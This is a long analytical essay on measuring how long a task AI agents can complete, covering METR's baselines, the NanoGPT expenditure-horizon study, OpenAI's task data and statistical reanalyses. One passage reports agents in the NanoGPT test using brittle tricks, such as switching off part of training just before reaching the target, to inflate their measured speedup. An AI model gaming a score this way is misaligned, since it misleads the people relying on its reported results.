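Chan's $1 million is a small sum for the companies whose models METR tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and one at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. At those rates, a researcher at the 90th percentile would spend $1 million in 43 days, and a hundred median researchers would spend it in just over four. In about six weeks, the same hundred would spend $10.4 million, the bill for one-month tasks.

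This is a good answer to the claim that the baselines are unaffordable. If knowing when AI can do a month of skilled work is as important as METR and its critics both seem to think, $10 million is a reasonable price. The $64 million in the table would be harder to justify for a suite that might last only a year, but a large company could still afford it.

METR takes no cash from AI developers, however, so they can't pay it to run baselines. A developer could pay for its own baselines, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's choice of tasks and people. The company's engineers would be convenient baseliners, but they are used to working with AI and may know some of the code, which would shorten their times.

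A reader of Chan's post proposed offsetting the cost by running trials on real tasks that need doing anyway. This would reduce the cost of the first baseline, but the second person to complete the same project would produce nothing new. Also, nobody can score later models fairly on a project once its solution is public.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that money is not the only constraint on timing people. The same assessment gives its agents' success rates on research assignments that would take a person an estimated two to four hours or four to eight hours. OpenAI did not base this comparison on timed human attempts, even though it spends this much on agents.

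More money cannot shorten a single attempt. A one-month task takes a month for the tester and another for the baseliners, unless METR starts timing people on a task that nobody has checked. For a task of one working year, the two steps take two years. Horizons would double six times in that period at a four-month doubling time.

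## July to November 2026: estimates in place of timed work, and a second task suite

People have already done much technical work that took weeks or months. If researchers can estimate afterwards how much effort that work took, they can compare it with an AI agent's performance without paying anyone to repeat it. METR tried this in July 2026 on a public programming project. OpenAI estimated how long people would need for tasks that its researchers had given directly to AI agents. In November, METR's second task suite added much longer tasks, whose durations were also estimated.

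### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To find this budget, researchers let the agent work on the problem and record its best result as its spending grows, counting the cost of computing time for its experiments. They also estimate how much improvement the same money would buy in human work. Unlike a time horizon, which uses only passes and failures and does not fix how much an agent may spend, the expenditure horizon uses the whole range of scores and includes the budget in the result. It requires no baseline for any particular task, only the human cost of each further improvement.

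If every 1% improvement costs about the same in human work, a single number *c* describes the human side. An agent that has spent *x* dollars and achieved an improvement of *s*(*x*) percent has done what people would do for *c* × *s*(*x*) dollars. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two amounts are equal:

*x* = *c* × *s*(*x*)

Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $500 and nothing after that, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person with that budget matches the agent. But the agent saves its user at most $2,000, and only if the user stops it at $500 and then hires a person. Letting it run to $2,500 saves nothing. METR thinks this saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate.

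The curves cross only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR compares agents and people to apple pickers. An agent quickly picks the apples on the low branches, but spending more money doesn't help it reach the high ones, which people can pick. If future agents no longer ran out first, the curves would not cross and those agents would have no expenditure horizon.

### The human cost of a faster NanoGPT

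METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time on the same type of hardware from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated how much human work this had taken by interviewing two leading contributors and using an AI model to assess the effort behind each record.

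The contributors estimated their hours for six records.

| Record | Speedup | Reported hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The average is 14 hours per 1%, but the values range from 4 to 53. The contributors also reported their hours from memory and gave wide ranges, such as 20 to 40 hours for each of the last two records.

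These figures are better than METR's baselines in one respect, because they include the time contributors spent on ideas that failed, which was most of their time. METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts. But the figures still omit people who tried and never set a record, so the true human time is higher. METR thought this group was probably small, since ten of the 38 contributors had produced 90% of the total speedup.

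The figures also leave out background thinking. One contributor estimated he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the contributors reported for an average record.

For the second estimate, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes and discussions behind each record and asked how long one experienced engineer would need to develop the improvement from scratch. The prompt warned that a five-line change might result from weeks of failed experiments. The model's answers averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%.

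METR checked the model's consistency by having it estimate some records both as a whole and step by step. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.88, but this consistency does not show that they were accurate. On the six records in the table, the model's estimates were only weakly related to the contributors' own. Record 46 had taken 40 hours, much of it spent reading and experimenting, but the resulting change was small and the model estimated about 7 hours.

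METR's instructions to the model also included example times, from half an hour for changing a single setting to 35 hours or more for a new invention. The average of 13 hours therefore partly reflects METR's view of how long such work takes.

### Whether the two estimates are independent

The original figures from the interviews and the AI model were 14 and 10 hours per 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports roughly 16 hours for both, and METR's summary gives the same impression.

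METR used the interviews to correct the model's estimates. On the six records, the contributors' hours added up to 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. This raised the model's figure to 15.8 hours per 1%, or about 16. At $150 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $300,000 a year, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The corrected estimate and the interviews give the same total for the six records by construction, so they could hardly have disagreed. The model also provides estimates for the records that the interviews did not cover, but the overall level of those estimates still depends on what two people remembered about the six.

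METR gave the correction a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62. Applying that range to the model's 10 hours implies a cost of $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The interval does not account for errors that all six reports share, such as the missing background hours.

METR also assumed that a 1% improvement always took the same effort, although the easiest improvements should run out first. The model's estimates showed no trend over time. Neither contributor felt they had become faster at finding improvements with experience, because the remaining ideas were harder to find, which offset their better tools and intuition. METR doubted that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

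### Results for six AI models

METR started six AI models from record 78, set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. When METR repeated the measurements to remove lucky results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final speedup of about 1%.

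METR recalculated the two best horizons using different assumed human costs. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speedup at which the agent and the person are equal.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

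A uniform error in task lengths changes time horizons by the same proportion, but an error in the human cost can change the expenditure horizon by a much larger proportion. Reducing the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

The reason is the shape of the agent's curve. Suppose the agent's improvement grows as a power of its spending, *s*(*x*) = *kx*^*a*, where *k* is a constant and *a* is less than 1. Solving for the horizon gives

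*x* = (*ck*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

When an agent has stopped finding improvements, *a* is zero and the horizon is proportional to the human cost. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the human cost makes the horizon four times as long. For Opus 4.8, the table implies that *a* is about 0.7 between the first two rows and nearly zero between the last two. The lower end of METR's range for the human cost, $1,600, falls in the part of the table where the horizon is more sensitive to that cost.

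METR acknowledged this sensitivity but expected that the speedup at which agents match people would change less than the budget would. This is true above $2,500. Below $2,500, Opus 4.8's speedup also shrinks, from 1.3% to 0.12%.

The horizons also include speedups from changes that the project would not accept. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the work of the two best models and would have rejected brittle tricks, such as switching off part of the training just before the model reaches the target. METR estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was acceptable. That leaves speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, so at $2,500 per 1% their horizons could be at most $2,250 and $1,250.

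Other features of the test made the agents look weaker. Their experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought its setup had made them wasteful. AI had produced some of the improvements before record 78, so the ones agents find most easily may already have been made. METR could not avoid this by starting from a much earlier record, because in trial runs from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 applied improvements it remembered from later records.

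The Decoder notes that METR had not tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment also covers only agents working alone, while most AI researchers use agents as assistants.

At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. This figure measures the value of an improvement, not the chance of completing a task of a given length, so it isn't a 50% time horizon. METR considers such conversions awkward when much of the money is spent on experiments. The method also requires a problem with a clear score, steady progress and people who remember how many hours they worked, so it can't supply durations for most long tasks in a varied suite.

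### OpenAI's estimated task hours

OpenAI has a large supply of real tasks because its researchers give work to AI agents throughout the day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorted these tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a stand-in for difficulty. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

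OpenAI updated the results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to TechRadar, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The curve from the first section can turn these rates into approximate time horizons. The calculation sets the length of each group of tasks to the geometric mean of the group's limits, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified. The resulting lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

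| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly grows. Two success rates are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of task lengths.

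Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Unlike METR, which uses a fixed suite, OpenAI's researchers choose new tasks every day.

Success rates differ greatly between types of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore change the overall success rate considerably. For example, if agents always succeed on 60% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from 20% to 70% of the work with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 24% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents.

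In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each group also became harder in ways that the estimated hours don't capture, the success rates would understate the agents' progress.

Errors in the estimated hours add to this. In the NanoGPT study, the AI model's estimates were too short by a factor of 1.58. If OpenAI's estimates were too short by the same factor, the tasks it lists at two to four hours would take 3.2 to 6.3 hours, and the agents' horizons would be longer than they appear.

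The amount of human help an agent received also matters. In the September data, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, whereas METR's agents get no such help. TechRadar describes the November figures as the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's data with the horizons predicted by METR's trend. He estimated that AI agents inside OpenAI had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Similar data from Google gave about nine minutes. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate.

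A factor of 33 puts the prediction for OpenAI at almost nine hours. That prediction comes from a rule of thumb, not a measurement: the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some extrapolation is reasonable because OpenAI had newer models by October, but extrapolation accounts for about half of the factor of 33.

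Differences in task length explain part of the rest. METR's durations are for a skilled person who is new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be much faster, by up to a factor of ten in Naam's estimate. That would reduce the gap from 33 to about 3. The largest ratio between METR's staff and its contractors, 18, would remove nearly the whole gap, but it comes from a single five-minute problem.

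Task lengths cannot easily explain how the gap has changed. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap widened. If experts were faster than newcomers by a constant factor, the two growth rates would be equal. METR's small comparison suggests that familiarity saves proportionally less time on longer tasks, which would have narrowed the gap as horizons grew.

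The tasks also differ. Naam argues that METR selects unusually tidy problems because it scores them automatically. A researcher at OpenAI, by contrast, may leave out something the agent needs to know or ask for something that turns out to be impossible. Failures caused by such requests can occur on tasks of any length, and they lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon.

If 15% of requests fail whatever the agent does, it must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. With the average slope from METR's 2025 suite, these failures would reduce the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to about two-thirds. Combined with a tenfold difference in task lengths, the fivefold reduction would more than account for the gap. But Naam's adjustment already covers some failures of this kind, and he found that the uncertainty about them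 did not change his overall conclusions much.

Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, though he accepts that it may be correct for METR's own tasks. His comparison is good evidence that a four-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do four hours of a researcher's work. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because his series covers a few months, the tasks changed during that time, and their lengths were estimated. The success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks also suggest that the 50% horizon was still growing quickly.

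### METR's second task suite

METR published its own attempt to measure longer work two days after OpenAI's update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the study. According to that summary, the new suite (TH2) adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR found that some AI capabilities were still growing exponentially.

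The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, as they were for most of METR's long tasks in TH1.1. Newsroom America also describes the difficulty of METR's tasks as the time human testers took, but that can apply only to the tasks METR timed.

Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining in the same appendix. The two are related because timing people on a task is the most direct way to check an estimate of its difficulty. METR had checked estimates this way on its earlier tasks, but the check is possible only for tasks that people have completed while being timed. Estimators who are accurate on eight-hour tasks may still misjudge a project of several weeks.

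The NanoGPT study gives one reason to expect this. The AI model underestimated the effort most on records that had required a lot of experimentation, because abandoned ideas leave little trace in the finished code. A longer project leaves more room for false starts, so someone who estimates its length from a finished solution may miss a larger share of the work. People who estimate a project's length in advance could also underestimate it, or overestimate it if they allow generously for unforeseen problems.

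Some of the new evaluations do not use human time as a scale. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", but its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. In another evaluation, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

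Evaluations like the first also change when METR has to pay for human work. METR can reuse a baseline for each new model, but someone has to judge that model's designs. If a researcher needs an hour to score one design, scoring six attempts by each of 20 models takes 120 hours for a single task, or $18,000 at $150 an hour. This scoring produces a grade, which METR cannot place on the same axis as a task length.

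AI companies improve their models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Progress there may carry over only partly to choosing a research direction, so open-ended tasks are still necessary. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the Berkeley faculty, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

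## Autumn 2026: how errors in task lengths affect the doubling time

Most long tasks in METR's suites have estimated durations, and some of these estimates are certainly wrong. If every duration is off by the same factor, all the horizons change but the doubling time does not. Random errors mostly blur the fitted curve and widen the intervals. The doubling time changes directly only if the factor by which durations are wrong grows or shrinks with task length.

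### Random errors

Suppose an agent completes every task shorter than four hours and fails every longer one. Now suppose that a random half of the tasks are recorded at twice their true length and the rest at half their true length. Tasks recorded at five hours then really take either two and a half hours or ten, and the agent completes only the shorter ones. If the suite has equally many tasks in each doubling of length, the agent's success rate, measured against recorded length, is 100% below two hours, 50% from two to eight hours and 0% above eight hours, instead of dropping from 100% to 0% at four hours.

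The middle of the drop is still at four hours, so the 50% horizon hardly moves, but the fitted curve is much flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon. METR's estimates are typically off by about a factor of three. Errors of that size turn a true slope of 1 into a fitted slope of roughly 0.85, and the 80% horizon falls from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a fifth. METR (2026) guessed that correcting for the noise would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

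If the noise shortens every model's 80% horizon by a similar proportion, the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%.

Random errors do affect the trend at the upper end of the suite, where the longest recorded task lengths are more often overestimates than underestimates. METR's rough correction cut the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Older models' horizons are far shorter than those tasks, so they change less. The noise therefore lengthens newer models' horizons more than older models', as an error that grows with task length does.

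### Errors that grow with task length

If the recorded horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, once every 4 months. If the 1-hour tasks have the right length but the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, the true horizon has doubled only three times, once every 5.3 months. If the 16-hour tasks really take 32 hours, it has doubled five times, once every 3.2 months.

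The table also shows how much longer the horizon would then take to reach one working month of 167 hours.

| True length of the "16-hour" tasks | Doublings in 16 months | Doubling time | Further time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 5.3 months | 23 months |
| 11 hours | 3.5 | 4.6 months | 18 months |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 23 hours | 4.5 | 3.6 months | 10 months |
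| 32 hours | 5 | 3.2 months | 8 months |

If the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, the forecast moves later by nearly 10 months. The horizon must double once more, which would add 4 months at the old rate, and each remaining doubling takes longer, which adds nearly 6 months more.

METR's 30% correction would put the true horizon at 11.2 hours and the doubling time at 4.6 months. A 60% correction would give 6.4 hours and 6 months. The eight-hour limit on baselines causes the opposite error by making tasks look shorter than they are. In the five-person example, it reduced the estimate for a 9-hour task to 4.9 hours. If the 16-hour estimates were too low by the same factor, those tasks would really take 29 hours, and the doubling time would be 3.3 months.

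Errors in task lengths change the doubling time only if the short and long tasks are off by different factors. If the 16-hour tasks are right but the one-hour tasks really take two hours, the horizon has doubled three times instead of four. The annotators' estimates for the easy SWE-bench tasks had an error of this kind.

In general,

true doubling time = recorded doubling time × *n*/(*n* + log₂ *m*)

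Here *n* is the recorded number of doublings, and *m* is the ratio of true to recorded length for the long tasks, divided by the same ratio for the short tasks. The short-task ratio is 1 if their recorded lengths are correct. In that case, if tasks recorded as 16 hours really take 8, *m* is one half and its base-2 logarithm is −1, so the doubling time is 4 × 4/3, or about 5.3 months.

A given error therefore does less damage to a trend with more doublings.

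| Growth in horizons | Recorded doublings | Doubling time if the longest tasks really take half as long | Doubling time if they really take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3, 2025 suite | 12 | 9% longer | 8% shorter |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 6.5 | 18% longer | 13% shorter |
| 1 to 16 hours | 4 | 33% longer | 20% shorter |
| 4 to 16 hours | 2 | 100% longer | 33% shorter |

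These calculations assume that the error grows steadily with task length. It might instead begin abruptly at the length where task durations are estimated instead of timed. Suppose that METR tests a new leading model every four months and records horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, but the last should be 8. A straight line through the corrected points gives a doubling time of 5 months, slightly less than the 5.3 months above, even though the corrected horizons double every four months until they reach 8 hours and then stop growing.

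An error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks can therefore hide a slowdown or create a false one. It could also make exponential growth look faster than exponential, and some forecasts depend heavily on which of the two it is. METR's January 2026 note cites the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding. The model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Changing that setting can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

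### The November reanalysis

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that treated the length of each task as uncertain instead of fixed. It accounted for the failed human attempts, the small number of successful attempts on most tasks, and the guesswork in the lengths of tasks that no baseliner solved, all of which METR's calculation leaves out. It carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling times.

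| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling times | Changed by less than 10% in every variation |
| Confidence intervals of the horizons | 14% wider once they include uncertainty in human times |
| Horizons, if all human times are off by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Horizons, once failed attempts count | 28% to 47% longer |

METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, so a 10% change would be nine days. Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 lengthens the doubling time by 108 days.

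The intervals widen by only 14% because independent errors combine through their squares. If the uncertainty from the human times is 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty METR already counts from the choice of tasks and runs, the combined uncertainty is √(1 + 0.55²), or 1.14, times as large. For Claude Opus 4.6, an interval 14% wider on a logarithmic scale would run from about 4.4 to 84 hours, instead of METR's 5 to 66. METR's 2025 sensitivity analysis also found that independent noise in the task lengths mattered little.

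The factor of 2.3 is an error of the same size for tasks of every length. It could arise if METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or slow for their profession. A horizon measured at 12 hours could then actually be 5 hours or 28. With a four-month doubling time, an error this large would move the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by nearly five months. Counting the failed attempts would move it by six to ten weeks.

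### What failed attempts reveal about a task's length

Survival analysis shows why counting failed attempts raises the estimated length of a task. It finds the typical completion time that makes the whole record of attempts most probable. For each success, it uses the probability of finishing at the recorded time, and for each failure, the probability of needing more time than the person spent.

In the five-person example, if people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, survival analysis gives 10.4 hours, which is much closer to the true 9.0 than METR's 4.9 is. If the three who ran out of time had given up after one hour, the result would be 5.3 hours, because knowing that a task takes someone more than an hour barely helps distinguish a five-hour task from a ten-hour one.

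This largely addresses one of METR's reasons for dropping failures, which was that many had nothing to do with a task's difficulty. An early failure caused by a broken computing environment barely affects the result, but a late one still makes the task look too long. The method also has no obvious way to handle someone who submitted a wrong answer after six hours, since more time might not have helped.

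The length of a task is harder to estimate when nobody solved it. If all five people had failed at eight hours, a longer assumed length would always fit the record better. An analyst could rule out short lengths but couldn't distinguish 20 hours from 200 without other information, such as an expert's estimate and its margin of error. METR's margin of a factor of four comes from tasks that somebody did solve, which are probably easier to estimate than tasks that nobody solved.

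If failures are more common on long tasks, counting them should raise the estimated lengths of long tasks the most and shorten the doubling time. Even if the correction spanned the full published range, from 28% at the start of a trend to 47% at the end, the difference would be a fifth of a doubling. In a trend of four doublings, that would shorten the doubling time by about 5%, which is within the 10% that ErnestScribbler reports.

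A single pseudonymous author published the reanalysis, and it has not been peer reviewed. AI wrote practically all the code, while the author wrote the post and developed the ideas with the AI. The code is public, so anyone can check it. Until someone does, the figures are best read as support for the arithmetic above, which already implies that independent errors should barely change a long trend.

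### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks, and warned that such a pattern could change the doubling time. Suppose Ana works twice as fast as Ben on everything.

| | Ana's time | Ben's time | Who METR times | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 hour | 2 hours | Ben | 2 hours |
| Long task | 8 hours | 16 hours | Ana | 8 hours |

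Ana and Ben each take eight times as long on the long task as on the short one, which is three doublings. The recorded lengths differ by a factor of four, which is two doublings. If AI's time horizon grows from the short task to the long one in a year, its doubling time is four months using either person's times, but six months using the recorded lengths.

This bias would therefore make AI progress look slower than it is. If the people timed on 16-hour tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true doubling time of 3.1 months. This 23% change is more than twice the largest change ErnestScribbler found in any variation.

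There are two reasons to expect some bias of this kind. Rein had told Filan that long tasks need more specialised people. And even if METR assigned tasks at random, the people who succeed at a hard task would tend to be stronger than those who fail, and only the times from successful attempts count.

The bias may be reversed for the shortest tasks, on which METR's own employees timed themselves. If the employees were faster than the contractors, the recorded lengths of these tasks are too short relative to the rest, which makes the trend since 2019 look faster than it was.

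Most long tasks have no successful baseline, so the baseliners' skill cannot directly affect the estimated lengths of those tasks. It could affect them indirectly if the estimators judged new tasks by comparing them with timed ones.

ErnestScribbler asked METR for a record of who made each attempt, which is needed to test for the bias. With it, a statistician could separate the effects of task length, the person's speed and chance on each completion time. This works only if some people attempted both short and long tasks. If Ana had attempted only long tasks and Ben only short ones, nobody could tell whether Ana was fast or the long tasks were easier than they looked. The 140 HCAST baseliners made about four attempts each, so there may be enough overlap for a rough answer.

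### Fitting the link between human time and AI difficulty

Even with perfectly accurate task lengths, one doubling of the horizon may require much more AI progress than another. METR's formula treats all doublings as equally hard. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in two different ways, each time using all 228 tasks in TH1.1.

Their first method replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

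log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

As before, *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time. Each AI model has its own ability *a*, but all models share the slope *b* and the curve *f*, which converts human time into difficulty. In METR's formula, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and require only that it never falls as tasks get longer.

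Sharing the curve matters because a single AI model's results contain too little information to determine a curve. In March, METR had tried a separate spline for each model, and these did not predict results better than the simpler formula. METR's most accurate version gave all the models the same slope, so Nguyen and Fithian used that version for comparison.

The second method comes from item response theory and gives each task its own difficulty. A task's human time sets its expected difficulty, but its actual difficulty can be higher or lower, partly because of features it shares with other tasks in its family. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, even if both times are exact.

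This method also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. If runs were independent, a model would pass all its runs or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results would, so the method gives them less weight.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both new methods scored better on average than METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon was outside METR's 95% confidence interval. All the curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the new methods barely change the horizons of 2026's leading AI models.

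### Doublings that are not equally hard

The new curves differ most from METR's line between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. For a simplified example of how this affects the doubling time, suppose every doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a quarter of a unit. Suppose also that an AI's ability grows by one unit every six months.

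| Growth of the horizon | Doublings | Added difficulty | Time needed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 3 units | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 1 unit | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 3 units | 18 months | 6 months |

The horizon's growth speeds up fourfold and then slows down again, although the AI improves at a constant rate. Over the whole period, the horizon doubles every 4.2 months on average, which doesn't match the doubling time in any of the three stretches. Extrapolating that average beyond four hours would overestimate the rate of progress.

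METR's published chart shows no such burst. Nguyen and Fithian found a likely reason when they plotted each AI's ability score instead of its horizon. After simple rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. By assuming a straight line, METR may have measured general ability on its suite and expressed it in minutes. If so, the steady trend is good evidence that ability has grown steadily, but weaker evidence that the human time of the tasks AI can do has doubled at regular intervals.

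The flat stretch, where a doubling of the horizon requires the least progress, matters most for the shorter doubling times, which come from the trends since 2023 and since 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and several leading models of 2024 had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Both trends therefore start in the flat stretch and end where a doubling requires more progress.

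Nguyen and Fithian assumed for their analysis that the human times were accurate, so errors in those times could partly explain the flat stretch. If tasks recorded at 5 and 20 minutes often really take about 10, they will be equally hard for AI models. The way the suite was built may also contribute. Kwa and colleagues saw AI success drop abruptly between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer. If even the shortest HCAST tasks are unusually hard for AI, difficulty will rise less over the next few doublings in task length.

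*BRIDGE* (2026), which applied item response theory to several AI benchmarks at once, found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. It also found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The linear relationship is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's curve, since that curve is nearly straight outside its flat stretch and human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole.

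*BRIDGE* uses the straight line and AI models' performance on a task to infer how long people would need for it. This would avoid the cost of timing people on long tasks, but using it to measure the doubling time would be circular. If researchers estimate that a task takes people 100 hours by extending a line fitted to shorter tasks, without timing anyone on the task itself, then a 100-hour horizon shows only that the AI's ability has reached a certain point on that line.

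Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours, and suggest that the curve could again become unusually flat or steep. If it were as flat between one day and one month as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons would grow quickly from one day to one month with little improvement in AI. If it were steep, horizons could stall while AI kept improving.

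A plot of difficulty against human time would show either pattern if the human times are right. When the times are estimates, a flat stretch could mean that tasks estimated at 40 and 160 hours are equally hard for AI despite the difference in length, or that both take people about 80 hours. Only timing people on those tasks could show which is true.
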